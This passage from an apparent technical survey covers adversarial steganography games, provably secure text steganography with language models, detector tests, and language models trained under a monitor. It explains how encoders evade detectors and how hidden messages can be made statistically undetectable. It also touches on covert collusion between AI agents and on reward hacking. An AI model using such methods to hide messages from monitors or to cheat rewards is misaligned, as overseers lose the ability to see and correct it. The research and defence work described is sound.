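SPAR-RL, from Tang and co-authors, learns the costs by *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards. *Improving Cost Learning for JPEG Steganography by Exploiting JPEG Domain Knowledge*, a 2021 paper on adapting such methods to JPEG files, explains how it works. A *policy network* assigns probabilities that each pixel's value in a cover will go down, stay the same or go up. The system draws changes from these probabilities, and a second network, called the environment, acts as a detector and returns a reward. An image has far too many possible combinations of changes to try them all, so SPAR-RL treats each pixel as a separate decision and rewards all the decisions in parallel.

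At the end, the system converts the probabilities back into costs so that ordinary syndrome coding can hide a real message. If a pixel has the same probability p of going up as of going down, and λ is 1, the formula for probabilities gives

cost = ln(1/p − 2)

A pixel with a 20% chance of changing in each direction gets a cost of 1.1, and one with a 5% chance gets 2.9.

*MCTSteg* (2021) groups SPAR-RL with ASDL-GAN and UT-GAN as a deep-learning method for choosing where to make changes. Like them, SPAR-RL trains with one detector network rather than a growing set. It avoids their difficulty with the random draw because a reward can be given after an actual whole-number change.

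It did not transfer well to JPEG images. *Improving Cost Learning for JPEG Steganography by Exploiting JPEG Domain Knowledge* (2021) reports five independent runs of an adapted version, with P_e values of 11.6%, 11.6% and 12.4% in three runs and 21.7% and 22.0% in the other two. That spread is larger than the margin between many competing methods, and most of the multi-round games have been run only once because each takes so much computation.

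### Whether the rounds settle

ASO, the 2012 algorithm that also alternated between encoder and detector, did not converge. Bernard and colleagues prove that the min-max scheme converges if the detectors the sender considers are varied enough and the sender can evade any single one of them. It converges to the encoder's best fixed choice against a watcher who responds with the best detector of the kind considered.

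Bernard and colleagues report that the rounds settled in their 2019 experiments, which used ADV-EMB on JPEG images, and that the results confirmed the proof. The 2022 paper likewise describes ADV-EMB as quickly reaching a maximum error rate. The runs with Backpack ended before they settled. On JPEG images, XuNet's P_e mostly kept rising. On uncompressed images at 0.5 bits per pixel, Backpack raised it from 15% to 20% in two rounds, then it dropped and began to fluctuate. Bernard and colleagues call this overshooting. Backpack finds images that every existing detector classifies as covers, but it makes changes that the next detector easily learns to detect. That detector joins the set, and the encoder has to avoid the new mistake as well. In theory the swings die out, but eight rounds weren't enough, and more would have taken too much computation. With the weaker ADV-EMB attack, P_e dipped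 at first and then climbed steadily to 21% in eight rounds. A second group, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2021), ran the scheme for nine rounds with their own attack and also produced images that were harder for retrained detectors to recognise than ADV-EMB's.

So far, extra rounds have helped the encoder when it had to evade all the earlier detectors, and hurt it in the one long game where it had to evade only the latest. The gains are largest against the detector designs it was built to evade. The results for SRNet and the rounding detector show how much of the gain a watcher can undo by choosing a design that the sender left out. The newest design in Bernard and colleagues' tests dates from 2021.

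## When neither side moves last: the 2019 equilibrium study

In the five rounds that Tang and colleagues played, each side saw the other's latest move before responding, and moving last was a great advantage. Often neither side can move last. The sender picks a setting without knowing which examples the detector trained on, and the watcher trains the detector without knowing that setting. Shi and colleagues measured what happens then.

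### Pure and mixed strategies

In the image with one smooth and one textured spot, an encoder that always used the same spot would be making a fixed choice, which game theorists call a *pure strategy*. No pair of fixed choices was stable, because the watcher would examine the encoder's usual spot and the encoder would then switch to the other.

A *mixed strategy* gives each option a probability. The Nash equilibrium in that example was mixed, with the encoder using the smooth spot 40% of the time. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

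In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side can announce its equilibrium probabilities in advance and still do no worse than the equilibrium result, as long as its individual choices stay unpredictable.

### How the team measured the payoffs

The encoder in this game applies Tang and colleagues' ADV-EMB attack to S-UNIWARD's costs, but uses the same adjustable share of pixels in every image instead of the smallest share that works. This share is the attack strength, which the watcher has to guess. In its move, the watcher chooses the strength of the stego images that the detector trains on.

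They used the 10,000 BOSS photographs at 0.4 bits per pixel. The detector was Xu-Net, a 2016 network for uncompressed images. For each of 21 strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, they trained one Xu-Net on 4,000 covers and the 4,000 matching stego images. They used another 1,000 pairs to pick the best version of the network and 5,000 to test it. Every detector was then run on test images of every strength, which gave a table of 441 error rates. These are some of the values of P_e:

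| Encoder's strength | Detector trained on 0 | Trained on 0.05 | Trained on 0.10 | Trained on 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain S-UNIWARD) | 20.9% | 26.3% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 0.05 | 39.0% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 49.9% |
| 0.10 | 54.7% | 27.1% | 20.1% | 49.6% |
| 0.30 | 58.1% | 31.4% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 58.7% | 37.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The last three figures in the first row are recalculated from Shi and colleagues' miss rates and the false-alarm rates implied by other rows. P_e is the average of these two rates. For example, at strength 0.75, the detector trained on 0.05 misses 52.8% of stego images and has a P_e of 37.8%, so its false-alarm rate must be 2 × 37.8 − 52.8 = 22.8%. False alarms occur only on covers, so the encoder doesn't affect this rate. The same detector misses 29.8% of plain S-UNIWARD images, which gives a P_e of 26.3%. The detector trained on 0.10 misses 96.8% of plain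 S-UNIWARD images and raises false alarms on 4.1% of covers, which gives 50.5%.

That detector catches nearly every strongly attacked image but misses almost every ordinary stego image, so it has evidently learned to recognise the attack and not the hidden message. The detector trained on 0.05 is mediocre at detecting both kinds of image.

The watcher wants a low P_e, while the encoder wants a high miss rate and doesn't care about false alarms, so their aims aren't exactly opposite. But the encoder can't influence false alarms, so it raises P_e whenever it raises the miss rate. Shi and colleagues prove that the game therefore has the same equilibria as one in which the encoder tries to raise P_e and the watcher tries to lower it. Standard software can solve that kind of game quickly.

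### The game with two options each

Most of the result already appears if the encoder may use only strengths 0 and 0.75 and the watcher may train only on 0.05 and 0.10:

| Encoder's strength | Detector trained on 0.05 | Detector trained on 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.75 | 37.8% | 2.1% |

With any pair of fixed choices, one side can do better by switching. If the encoder uses 0 and the watcher uses the 0.05 detector, the encoder does better by switching to 0.75. The watcher then switches to the 0.10 detector and catches almost everything, so the encoder goes back to 0 and the watcher goes back to the 0.05 detector.

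Let p be the probability that the encoder uses strength 0. The watcher has no reason to prefer either detector when both have the same P_e on average:

26.3p + 37.8(1 − p) = 50.5p + 2.1(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.60, and both sides of the equation come to about 31%. The same calculation for the watcher gives the 0.05 detector a probability of about 81%. The watcher could keep both detectors and pick one at random for each image, with those odds.

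With all 21 strengths available to each side, P_e at the equilibrium is 30.8%. The encoder uses strength 0 for 47.6% of images, 0.05 for 14.0% and 0.75 for 38.4%. The watcher uses the 0.05 detector 81.2% of the time, the 0.50 detector 14.8% and the 0.10 detector 4.0%. P_e is 20.9% when there is no attack and the detector is trained for that case, so the attack raises it by almost ten percentage points. The miss rate rises from 24.0% to 42.9%.

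The error rates change fastest at low strengths, so Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 values spaced more closely there. P_e at the equilibrium fell to 29.0% and the miss rate to 36.3%. The watcher gained because the new grid included a detector trained on images at strength 0.06, which is a better compromise than its neighbours. Its P_e is 32.1% on plain S-UNIWARD images and 18.6% on images at strength 0.90. The watcher now divides its choices between the 0.05 and 0.06 detectors, and the encoder uses strength 0.90 for 23.3% of images and no attack for the other 76.7%.

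The encoder benefits from an attack that it seldom carries out. If it never used the strong attack, the watcher could use the detector trained on plain S-UNIWARD images and bring P_e back to 20.9%. But that detector misses nearly every image at strength 0.90, so the watcher has to train on attacked images and becomes worse at recognising ordinary ones.

### What the last move is worth

The same tables show how much either player would gain by seeing the other's choice first. If the encoder has to commit to one strength and the watcher then picks the best detector for it, the encoder's best choice is 0.05 on either grid. If the watcher has to commit first, its best choice is the detector trained at strength 0.05 on the coarse grid and 0.06 on the finer one.

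| Who knows what | P_e, coarse grid | P_e, finer grid |
|---|---|---|
| The watcher knows the encoder's strength | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Neither knows the other's choice | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| The encoder knows which detector is in use | 37.8% | 32.1% |

Even when the watcher knows the strength, its error rate is at least five points above the 20.9% for plain S-UNIWARD, so that much of the encoder's gain doesn't depend on secrecy. On the finer grid, moving last instead of first gains either side about six points. This is far less than in Tang and colleagues' rounds, where the encoder could attack whichever detector the watcher had just trained. In Shi and colleagues' game, the encoder always takes its gradients from the detector trained on plain S-UNIWARD images, even when the watcher is using another one. An encoder with a copy of the watcher's current detector would probably raise the error rate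 well above 32.1%.

### Training one detector on a mixture

So far, each detector was trained on a single strength, and the watcher switched between detectors. Shi and colleagues also trained a single detector on a mix of strengths, in roughly the proportions of the watcher's equilibrium strategy. On the coarse grid, the training set had 3,252 stego images at strength 0.05, 120 at 0.10 and 628 at 0.50. They tested this detector against an encoder that kept to its equilibrium strategy, and for comparison trained another detector on equal numbers of images at all 21 strengths.

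| P_e against the encoder's equilibrium strategy | Coarse grid | Finer grid |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between detectors | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| One detector, all strengths equally | 26.0% | 30.2% |
| One detector, equilibrium proportions | 20.7% | 28.8% |

Mixed training eliminated the encoder's gain on the coarse grid but had almost no effect on the finer grid. The 0.2-point difference there is within sampling error, given 5,000 test images of each kind.

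The training sets probably explain the difference. The coarse mixture included hundreds of strongly attacked images, so one network could learn both the marks of the strong attack and the fainter traces of the weak one. The mixture for the finer grid contained only strengths 0.05 and 0.06, although the encoder used 0.90 for nearly a quarter of its images. A detector trained on the encoder's proportions, with three plain S-UNIWARD images for every strongly attacked one, might well have done better, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

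The 20.7% figure also makes the watcher look stronger than it is, because the encoder wasn't allowed to react. If the detector recognised strong attacks, the encoder would stop using them. Shi and colleagues suggest a larger game in which both sides choose among mixtures, but leave it for future work because it would require training networks for a great many mixtures.

Their tables still suggest how such a game would end. Giving the watcher more options can only lower P_e at the equilibrium, so on the finer grid it can't be above 29.0%. An encoder that always used strength 0.05 would keep P_e at 26.3% or more against every detector in the table. The equilibrium should lie between these two figures unless mixed training produces a detector that does better on those images than all 21 in the table. The attack would then gain the encoder five to eight points, similar to what Tang and colleagues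 measured on JPEG images against fresh detectors.

### One attack, one setting and one old network

A Nash equilibrium is stable only against the options in the payoff table. The options here are limited to one attack with one adjustable number, and the payoffs may be quite different in other settings. When the encoder used a fixed share of 30%, a fresh detector had a P_e of 22.8% in Tang and colleagues' JPEG experiments but only 2.0% on Shi and colleagues' uncompressed photographs. If strong attacks are that much harder to detect in JPEG files, an encoder would use them more often, and the equilibrium would shift.

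Encoders also have other attacks available. *Natias* (2024), a later paper on adversarial embedding, argues that methods aimed at a detector's final output fool that detector but don't work well against others. Its full title indicates that its attack is based on individual neurons in the network instead. A watcher could also bring in a different kind of detector. Either change would add rows or columns to the payoff table that nobody has measured.

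Xu-Net was already an old design by 2019. *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* (Kheddar, Hemis and colleagues, 2023) reviews tests on ALASKA#2 in which researchers adapted networks pretrained on everyday pictures to find hidden data in JPEG files. These networks had a weighted AUC of 93.85%, where 100% is perfect detection, compared with 92.27% for SRNet trained from scratch. Newer networks could reduce P_e both with and without the attack, so the gap between 20.9% and 29.0% might widen or narrow. A network that could learn weak and strong traces together would remove the dilemma that gives the encoder much of its gain. The small training set of 4,000 pairs may also have made it harder for Xu-Net to learn both.

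A watcher might also do better by lowering the cut-off score above which a detector flags an image. The 0.10 detector misses 96.8% of plain stego images but flags only 4.1% of covers. In the 2020 journal version, Shi and colleagues added a second game, in which the watcher fixes the false-alarm rate and tries to reduce misses, and they calculated equilibria for both games.

### Equilibrium studies before and since

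Older work derived equilibria from mathematical models of covers. *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography* (Schöttle and Böhme, 2015) extends an earlier game about where to hide changes by letting the watcher sometimes misjudge which place suits the encoder better. Schöttle and Böhme prove that always using the best place is optimal only if the watcher can't identify it at all or if perfect hiding is possible. They also cite measurements in which a watcher recovered more than 98% of the likely positions from the stego image alone. Their result depends on the watcher having to choose where to look, much as Shi and colleagues' result depends on training each detector on one strength.

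Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 measurement with newer detectors. The min-max scheme in *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* lets the encoder vary far more than a single strength, but it assumes that the watcher moves last. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022), which concerns attacks on classifiers in general, proves that a mixed equilibrium exists even when the defender can choose every weight in a network, provided the choices are bounded and the payoff changes smoothly. The proof does not give the error rate at that equilibrium for a real steganographic detector, and a game of that size has far too many options to measure one by one.

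*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) studies a simpler decision, in which one side chooses whether to hide a message and the other chooses whether to look for one. In each of the four combinations, at least one side would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is mixed, with each side choosing at random according to fixed probabilities. One of these probabilities depends only on the cost of looking relative to the benefit. The payoffs are based on amounts of money, so a watcher could use the model to decide when a search is worth paying for, but not to predict how quickly a detector recovers after the encoder changes.

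*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (August 2026), a proposal for detecting secret messages between AI agents, measures the contest round by round instead of looking for an equilibrium. In each round, the encoder searches for a way of hiding messages that gets a lower score from the detector while still sending enough data. The proposal reports the detector's average AUC over all rounds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. It also reports a half-life, the round in which the AUC has fallen halfway from its starting value to 0.5. A detector that starts at 0.90 reaches its half-life when its AUC falls to 0.70. The half-life depends on how thoroughly the encoder searches in each round, so comparing two detectors' half-lives is fair only if both face the same amount of searching.

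## Hidden messages in generated text, 2017 to 2026

The contests described so far used photographs, in which an encoder can change thousands of pixels by one step without anyone noticing. Text offers fewer choices. A sender can replace "big" with "large", but many words have no substitute that fits the sentence, and a single odd word can make a reader suspicious. Zhang and colleagues describe text as a low-entropy medium with little redundancy, so editing an existing text can hide only short messages. However, text has the advantage of usually arriving exactly as the sender wrote it, while websites often compress or resize images.

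Text is also poorly suited to co-training. An image encoder can use a detector's gradient to decide which way to adjust each pixel. ASDL-GAN and UT-GAN had to smooth over the jump between whole-number changes, but half a brightness step is still meaningful. No word lies halfway between "late" and "cancelled", so a text encoder can't act on a gradient that points from one towards the other. Each word also changes which words are likely to follow. Training by reward needs no gradient through the words, and the later experiments with monitored language models rely on it.

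Language models made much longer messages possible. A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Ordinary software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A steganographic encoder instead uses the message's bits to choose each token. The receiver runs the same model on the same prompt to recalculate the probabilities, then works out which bits led to each token.

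### The first neural encoders and their detectors

Fang, Jaggi and Argyraki built one of the earliest systems for hiding messages in generated text in *Generating Steganographic Text with LSTMs* (2017). An LSTM is a neural network that reads a text one word at a time. Their encoder splits the vocabulary at random into *bins*, each of which stands for a pattern of bits. With two bins, half the words mean 0 and half mean 1, and the encoder writes the most likely word from the half that matches the next bit of the message. If the most natural next word is in the other half, the encoder has to write a less suitable one.

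RNN-Stega, a 2018 system, chooses each word from only the most likely candidates and uses Huffman coding, which gives more likely words shorter codes. A word with a one-bit code is chosen half the time and a word with a two-bit code a quarter of the time, whatever probabilities the model gave them. In 2019, Dai and Cai added a rule that hides bits only where this distortion of the probabilities is small.

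Zhang and colleagues rebuilt these encoders with the same language model and trained two neural detectors to distinguish 1,000 texts generated by each encoder from 1,000 written by humans. The table gives the results for news. The leak is the relative entropy between the model's word probabilities and the encoder's, converted here from bits to nats.

| Encoder | Bits per word | Leak per word (nats) | P_e of the two detectors |
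|---|---|---|---|
| Bins, two groups | 1.0 | 1.90 | 11%, 14% |
| Huffman, top 2 words | 1.0 | 1.62 | 11%, 12% |
| Huffman, top 32 words | 3.9 | 0.58 | 29%, 34% |
| Huffman, only where distortion is small | 0.8 | 0.18 | 44%, 46% |
| Arithmetic coding, top 300 words | 5.1 | 0.17 | 44%, 43% |
| Adaptive grouping (ADG) | 5.7 | 0.02 | 46%, 48% |

With Huffman coding, the larger payload was harder to detect, unlike with most image methods. A text encoder chooses every word whatever the payload size, and its text is closer to the model's ordinary output when it can choose among 32 words than when it can choose between two.

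Detectors with more training data did better. *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 stego texts for each encoder and payload. It tested six detectors on bins and two versions of RNN-Stega, with P_e ranging from 4% to 26%. The best detectors first learned from ordinary text which words usually follow which, then trained on labelled examples. At one bit per word, one of these had a P_e of about 4% on sentences from film reviews, which average 20 words, and 8% to 10% on tweets, which average 10. Longer texts would be easier to detect if each word leaked a little evidence, although reviews and tweets also differ in other ways.

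Both studies used human-written covers, so a detector could succeed partly by recognising machine-written text, whether or not it hid a message. Yi and colleagues found that a language model could separate most stego texts from human ones just by how predictable their words were. These results don't show how much of the detectors' success came from the hidden bits.

Detectors for text have also developed more slowly than encoders. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* reviews 148 encoding methods and 60 detectors. It finds that most of the generative encoders can use current large language models, while most detectors do not. Of the 60 detectors, 46 use the same collection of tweets from 2009. A low detection rate in this literature may therefore be due more to a weak detector than to a good encoder.

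Co-training never became the usual approach for text. GAN-TStega applied generative adversarial networks to the problem in 2020. Around the same time, VAE-Stega described a conflict between making text fluent and making it statistically similar to real writing. An encoder that always picks very likely words produces fluent sentences, but real writing contains more surprises. In 2025, Auto-Stega used an AI agent that invents, combines and updates its own embedding strategies as it runs. But most new methods since 2024 have needed no training, because their designers try to preserve the model's probabilities instead of trying to fool a detector.

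### What a small mismatch costs

Suppose that at some point in a text the model gives "big" a probability of 0.6 and "large" a probability of 0.4. A naive encoder writes "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Encrypted message bits look like coin flips, so each word appears half the time. The leak is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats

No reader would notice a single sentence, but 100 such choices leak about 2 nats in total, at which point the general lower bound on a detector's error is zero.

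A watcher who knows the model can exploit this by counting how often the writer chose the likelier word. In 100 choices, ordinary text contains the likelier word about 60 times and stego text about 50 times. If the watcher flags every text with a count of 55 or fewer, the false-alarm rate is about 18% and the miss rate 14%, for a P_e of 16%. With 400 choices, P_e falls to about 2%. In real text the pair of words differs from one position to the next, but the watcher can still count how often the writer chose the likelier of the two. A detector without the model has to learn the word probabilities from examples, which may be why Yi and colleagues' detectors benefited from training on ordinary text first.

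Sending fewer bits would help the naive encoder only within the limits of the square root law. Using "big" 60% of the time and the alternative 40% removes the leak altogether, and reduces the capacity of each choice only from 1 bit to at most 0.97 bits on average.

### From fooling a detector to matching the model

Ziegler, Deng and Rush came close to that limit in *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2019) by running *arithmetic coding*, a data-compression method, in reverse. The encoder reads the encrypted message as a binary fraction between 0 and 1. If the next word is "big" with a probability of 60% and "large" with a probability of 40%, "big" covers the range from 0 to 0.6 and "large" covers the rest. A message that starts 1011 is about 0.69, so the encoder writes "large". It then divides the range from 0.6 to 1 among the possible next words, in proportion to their probabilities, and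 writes the one whose range contains the message's fraction. The receiver narrows down the fraction with each word until its first digits are certain. A random fraction has a 60% chance of falling between 0 and 0.6, so "big" keeps its usual frequency.

Zhang and colleagues' ADG, short for adaptive dynamic grouping, sorts the possible next words into groups with equal total probability. Suppose that four words have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.25. The first two form one group and the last two another, each with a total of 0.5, and one message bit picks the group. The second group can be split again for another bit. The first can't, because one of its words has more than half of the group's probability, so the encoder picks between them at random in the usual proportions. If u groups have total probabilities η₁, η₂ and so on, the leak is

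Σ η × ln(u × η)

which is zero only if all the groups are equal. Real vocabularies rarely divide exactly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests the remaining leak was 0.02 to 0.03 nats per word, at least as large as in the example with "big" and "large". Their detectors still had a P_e of 45% or more because they saw one short text at a time and had little training data. A watcher with the model and a few hundred words could do much better, even though the paper calls ADG provably secure.

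Two later methods use a shared key to avoid such leftovers. Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, also gives each word a range. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) describes the encoder as scrambling the message with random-looking bits generated from the key, reading the result as a number and picking the word whose range contains it. Meteor's security proof has the same form as Hopper and colleagues'. Plain arithmetic coding has no such proof because it uses the same random digits for several words in a row.

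Discop (2023) uses *distribution copies*. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) explains the basic version. The encoder uses the key to generate a number r between 0 and 1. To send a 0, it writes the word whose range contains r. To send a 1, it adds ½ to r, subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more, and writes the word whose range contains the new number. Both numbers are equally random, so using either one leaves every word's probability unchanged. When both fall in the same word's range, that word carries no bit.

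The methods get very different payloads out of the same two words:

| Method | What happens with "big" (0.6) and "large" (0.4) | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| Naive coding | Each appears half the time, with a leak of 0.02 nats | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic coding | Both keep their usual frequency | 0.97 |
| Discop, basic version | The two points land on different words 80% of the time | 0.80 |
| Meteor, basic version | "Large" settles one bit and "big" settles none | 0.40 |
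| ADG | The pair can't be split evenly, so the encoder picks at random | 0 |

Newer methods waste less of the available entropy. According to the survey, a range-coding method by Yan and Murawaki uses nearly all of it while keeping every probability exact.

### Perfect security as a coupling

In 2023 Schroeder de Witt and colleagues described every perfectly secure encoder at once. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates their theorem, which is that an encoding procedure is perfectly secure if and only if it is induced by a *coupling*. A coupling is a table that pairs two sets of probabilities without changing either of them. This one pairs a message bit with the choice between "big" and "large":

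| | "big" | "large" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message bit 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Message bit 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Each row shows how the encoder chooses a word for one value of the bit. For a 0 it always writes "big". For a 1 it writes "large" four times out of five and "big" the fifth time. The totals on the right match the probabilities of an encrypted bit, and the totals at the bottom match the model's word probabilities, so a watcher who sees only the words sees the usual frequencies. If the receiver sees "large", the bit is certainly 1. If the word is "big", the bit is 0 with a probability of 83%, and further words can resolve the uncertainty.

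The theorem holds in both directions. Any table with the right totals gives an encoder whose output matches the model. Conversely, running a perfectly secure encoder many times and recording how often each message goes with each text gives a table with those totals.

A secure table can still be useless. If both rows read 30% and 20%, the totals are still correct, but the words carry no information about the message. The table above conveys 0.61 bits per word on average. A second theorem shows that the best table is the one with the lowest entropy, which concentrates the probability in as few cells as possible.

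Finding that table exactly is computationally hard, but good approximations exist. According to *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' method performed well with the language model GPT-2 and with WaveRNN, which generates audio. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), Yan and Murawaki point out that the receiver sometimes gets bits wrong and that the method is slow with a full vocabulary.

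### How the guarantees fail in practice

The proofs assume exact probabilities, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In arithmetic coding, the range of a very unlikely word can shrink to nothing, so the word never appears. In *STEALTH*, Fleshman (2026) calculates that with 32-bit ranges and the model Qwen2.5, the unreachable words have a combined probability of 1.7 in a million. About 1.8 million tokens of text without a hidden message would have only a 5% chance of containing none of these words, so a watcher with that much text could begin to suspect a hidden message. Early versions also discarded unlikely words deliberately. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on news, one detector's P_e rose from 37% to 44% when arithmetic coding could choose from 300 words instead of 100.

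Small numerical differences cause the receiver more trouble than the sender. Different types of processor add numbers in different orders, which slightly changes a model's probabilities. Fleshman tested arithmetic coding and Discop with three models. Both methods recovered every message when the receiver repeated the sender's computation on the same type of processor, but none on another type, although the probabilities differed by only about 1% per token. One known remedy is for both sides to calculate with 64-bit numbers, but few people run language models that way. Fleshman shows that a watcher with both the 64-bit and 16-bit versions of the model can distinguish comments generated with 64-bit numbers from ordinary 16-bit ones after seeing enough of them.

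Tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, causes another problem. The encoder may write "any" and "thing" as two tokens while the receiver's software reads "anything" as one, and from then on the two sides calculate different probabilities. In *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that Discop's receiver misread 1.8% to 2.8% of message bits in English and 1.7% to 6.3% in Chinese.

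Two earlier remedies fixed the errors by removing ambiguous tokens from the encoder's choices, but this broke the security guarantee. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a perplexity of 4 corresponds to an even choice among four words at every step. With 256 candidate tokens in English, the simpler remedy raised Discop's average perplexity from 4.6 to 63.7. Qi and colleagues instead use the message to pick a group of tokens that begin alike, and the shared key to pick one token from that group. This keeps all the probabilities the same, but the payload in that test fell from 1.8 to 0.4 bits per token.

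The way a text ends can also reveal that it hides a message. Meteor, Discop and arithmetic coding stop when the message runs out, which may leave the text unfinished, while a model normally continues until the text is complete. The survey lists such abrupt endings among the field's open problems. A sender can avoid them by letting the model finish the text, but the added words carry none of the message.

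A watcher can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that in most of these methods, changing one token changes the probabilities of every token after it. A censor who replaces a single word, as in the telegram about the father's death, can therefore make the rest of the hidden message unreadable.

The most serious gap is that all these guarantees use the model's own output, not human writing, as the cover against which the encoder's text is compared. A watcher who expects letters from a person only needs to recognise that a machine wrote them. The guarantees are useful only where machine-written text is already normal, or where the watcher can't tell it from human writing.

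### The STEALTH detection tests

Fleshman's paper proves that no efficient watcher can distinguish its texts with hidden messages from the model's ordinary output, then tests this with actual detectors. The texts are comments on news articles, generated by three models (Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with seven to nine billion parameters. The watcher knows everything except the key.

For each model, Fleshman collected 2,000 comments with hidden messages and two sets of 2,000 without. He generated one message-free set using the encoder's procedure for picking words, but with fresh random numbers, and the other using the standard procedure. Comparing these two sets shows how far the detectors' scores stray from chance when there are no messages to find. To check that the detectors worked, Fleshman also gave them text from arithmetic coding with very coarse 12-bit ranges, which has known flaws.

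Four neural detectors were trained on the text alone, and no article appeared in both the training and test data. Their scores are AUC values, the probability that a detector rates a random stego text (one carrying a hidden message) as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the strongest of the four, scored within 0.007 of 0.5 in every comparison of stego and honest text. The other three scored within 0.015, and none of the deviations was statistically significant.

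Those four scores prove little, because the check with flawed text showed that the detectors are weak, although having only 200 flawed texts per model made the task harder. RoBERTa recognised the 12-bit text from Llama and Qwen, with AUCs of 0.585 and 0.570, but not the text from Gemma. Two of the other detectors never recognised the 12-bit text.

A second test used the watcher's knowledge of the model to record each token's probability, its rank among all possible tokens and several related measurements, then trained three kinds of classifier on the results. AUCs were 0.48 to 0.52 for stego text and 0.48 to 0.54 for the comparison of the two honest sets. The same approach detected the 12-bit text from all three models, with AUCs of up to 0.67.

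The third test counted extremely unlikely tokens in a pool of about 880,000 tokens for each kind of comment, stego or honest. The table gives z-scores, which measure how far each count is from the expected count in units of sampling error. Scores above about 2 or below about -2 are suspicious. A positive score means there were too few rare tokens, and a negative score means there were too many.

| Text | Tokens rarer than 1 in 65,000 | Rarer than 1 in 17 million | Rarer than 1 in 4 billion |
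|---|---|---|---|
| STEALTH, with messages | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Honest, same procedure | −1.1 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Honest, standard procedure | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |

Text with no hidden message, generated by the standard procedure, failed the test because widely used software rounds its running total of probabilities and so produces too few of the rarest tokens. A watcher who relied on this test would accuse innocent users and miss the text that carried hidden messages. The failure also means that a model's ordinary output varies with the software that picks the words.

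These results are consistent with the proof but couldn't replace it, because the test could miss small leaks that add up over many comments. With 2,000 texts of each kind, sampling error moves an AUC by about 0.01, so roughly 0.52 is the smallest AUC distinguishable from chance. In the simple bell-curve case, that corresponds to a leak of 0.0025 nats per comment, which would add up to 1 nat over 400 comments, enough for the best detector to reach a P_e of 24%.

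The tests also covered only the first comment on each article, though about 6% of messages needed a second. If the sender stops as soon as a message is complete, the number of comments depends slightly on the key, and the proof only limits the watcher's resulting advantage to at most 6 percentage points. The proof rules out that advantage if the sender always posts the same number of comments.

### Where retraining stops helping

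If stego texts and covers have the same distribution, even the best detector can only guess, and a larger network or more examples won't help. For example, if an encoder writes "big" 60% of the time, as the covers do, a detector that counts words has a P_e of 50% however long the text is. If the method uses a key, a detector would have to break the keyed function to do noticeably better than guessing.

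A newly trained detector scoring 50% is not enough to show that an encoder has reached this point, as SRNet's failure on DeepMIH's images showed. Testing a detector on text with known flaws, like the text Fleshman used, at least shows what it can find, and a proof covers detectors that nobody has tried.

Retraining the detector becomes useful again when the sender departs from what the proof assumes, for example through coarse rounding, a careless fix for tokenisation or texts that break off early. Each leaves a difference that a detector can learn from the right examples. A detector trained on human-written covers instead of machine-written ones would catch even an encoder with D = 0, if the people being watched normally write for themselves. But it would be detecting machine-written text, so it would also flag everyone who uses a language model for innocent reasons.

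## Language models rewarded under a monitor, 2023 to 2026

People designed the text encoders described so far, and the language model mostly supplied word probabilities. Training that rewards some texts and penalises others can also change how a model writes. If a second model, the monitor, reads those texts and the reward falls when it flags one, the monitor acts as the detector. A hidden channel could then appear without anyone designing one, as in CycleGAN's maps.

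### How an objection reduces the reward

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. A loophole in the test program let the model pass without solving the problem, which is an example of *reward hacking*. Each training step with a monitor goes as follows:

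1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 16 problems.
2. A program gives an answer 0.5 points if the code compiles and 3 more if it passes the tests.
3. The monitor reads the answer and subtracts a penalty if it finds cheating.
4. Training compares each answer's total with those of the other answers to the same problem, then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

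Training encourages both correct solutions that the monitor passes and cheats that it misses, because each earns the same 3.5 points.

A monitor that catches enough cheating can still make it unprofitable on average. Wong and colleagues consider a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a model that solves about 35% of the problems when it tries honestly. With a penalty of 3 points, the expected rewards are

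honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.10 × 3 = 1.25

cheating: 3.5 − 0.90 × 3 = 0.80

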